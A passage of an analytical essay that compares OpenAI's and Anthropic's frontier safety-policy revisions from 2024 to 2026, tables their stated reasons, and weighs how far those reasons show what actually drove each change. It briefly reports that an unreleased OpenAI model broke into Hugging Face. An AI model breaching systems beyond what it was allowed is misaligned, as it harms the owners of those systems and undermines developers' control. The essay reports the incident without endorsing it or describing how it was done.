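That is a good reason to demand better safeguards, but a weaker reason to make them depend on what rivals do. Competition is part of the rule itself, although it was not the main reason OpenAI gave for the revision. The timing also resembles that of Anthropic's May 2025 change. Three months after the revision, OpenAI released the first model it treated as highly capable in biology.

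Law began to shape company safety policies in 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices matched California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance. Under SB 53, large developers must justify any material change to the framework they publish. Because both companies keep their original policies separate from their compliance documents, they can probably still revise much of those policies without satisfying a regulator.

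In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds that the framework's writers had imagined, mostly in 2023. OpenAI had decided that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking. Another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, but the company said that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

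That statement can be partly checked. OpenAI had told Axios earlier in August that it was pausing some work because of Astra's hacking ability, so it had a reason to act besides the breach. But the company knew about the breach by then, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have rewritten the whole framework that summer without the breach.

### What a company's reasons can prove

| Date | Company | What changed | Reason stated | Kind of reason |
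| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Fixed tests dropped; longer gap between evaluations | Tests go out of date; deadlines rushed the work | Mostly experience, some capability |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Limit of medium risk dropped; safeguards adjustable if rivals release similar models | Better models need real-world safeguards | Capability, with competition in the rule |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Insiders left out of a security standard | Main dangers lie elsewhere | Analysis of risk |
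| February 2026 | Anthropic | Unconditional promise replaced by company plans and industry recommendations | Unclear thresholds, slow governments, rivals | Capability, political climate, competition |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for automated research redefined | Earlier wording unclear | Mostly experience |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Rewrite announced | Models near critical thresholds | Capability, with an incident |
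| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training delay and 14-day wait, outside the policy's text | Need for higher safety standards as progress speeds up | Capability |

The companies' stated reasons for revising their policies do not include political turnover, except indirectly in February 2026. Amodei ran Anthropic throughout, and Sam Altman ran OpenAI except for a few days in November 2023, before its first framework came out. The effect of turnover below the chief executives is less clear, because several of OpenAI's senior safety staff left in 2024, and the April 2025 revision might have looked different if they had stayed.

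Companies cite capability most often when explaining their revisions, but they have an incentive to do so. A developer that says its models have outgrown its safety policy is also telling customers and investors how good the models are. Competition is a convenient reason too, since it lets a company present a weaker promise as something its rivals forced on it. Nearly all these explanations are therefore weak evidence of what caused the revisions. They show that the company had noticed a consideration and was willing to cite it publicly, but not that it would have decided differently without it.

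Admissions that embarrass a company deserve more weight. Anthropic gained little by disclosing that its evaluations were late, or that the race it feared had not yet arrived. Actions that hurt a company can also be better evidence than words. The training delay seems to be one, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, 11 days after the company had gone public. The price may have risen for other reasons, but investors didn't punish the company, and the delay may have hurt it less than Amodei suggested.

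The number of revisions is a poor guide to how much each company responded to new capabilities. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, while OpenAI, seeing much the same technical progress, completed one full revision of its framework and announced another. Anthropic issues a new version even to clarify a definition, so counting each version as a reopening would mostly measure how the company records changes.

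An appendix to Anthropic's policy may eventually allow a fairer test of whether competition kept the company from making a firmer promise. In it, Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model can make a strong case for the model's safety, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and will delay its own models until it can. If competition was the obstacle, Anthropic should become stricter once its rivals can make that case. However, the test depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the evidence, and the board can amend the appendix before anyone can apply the test.
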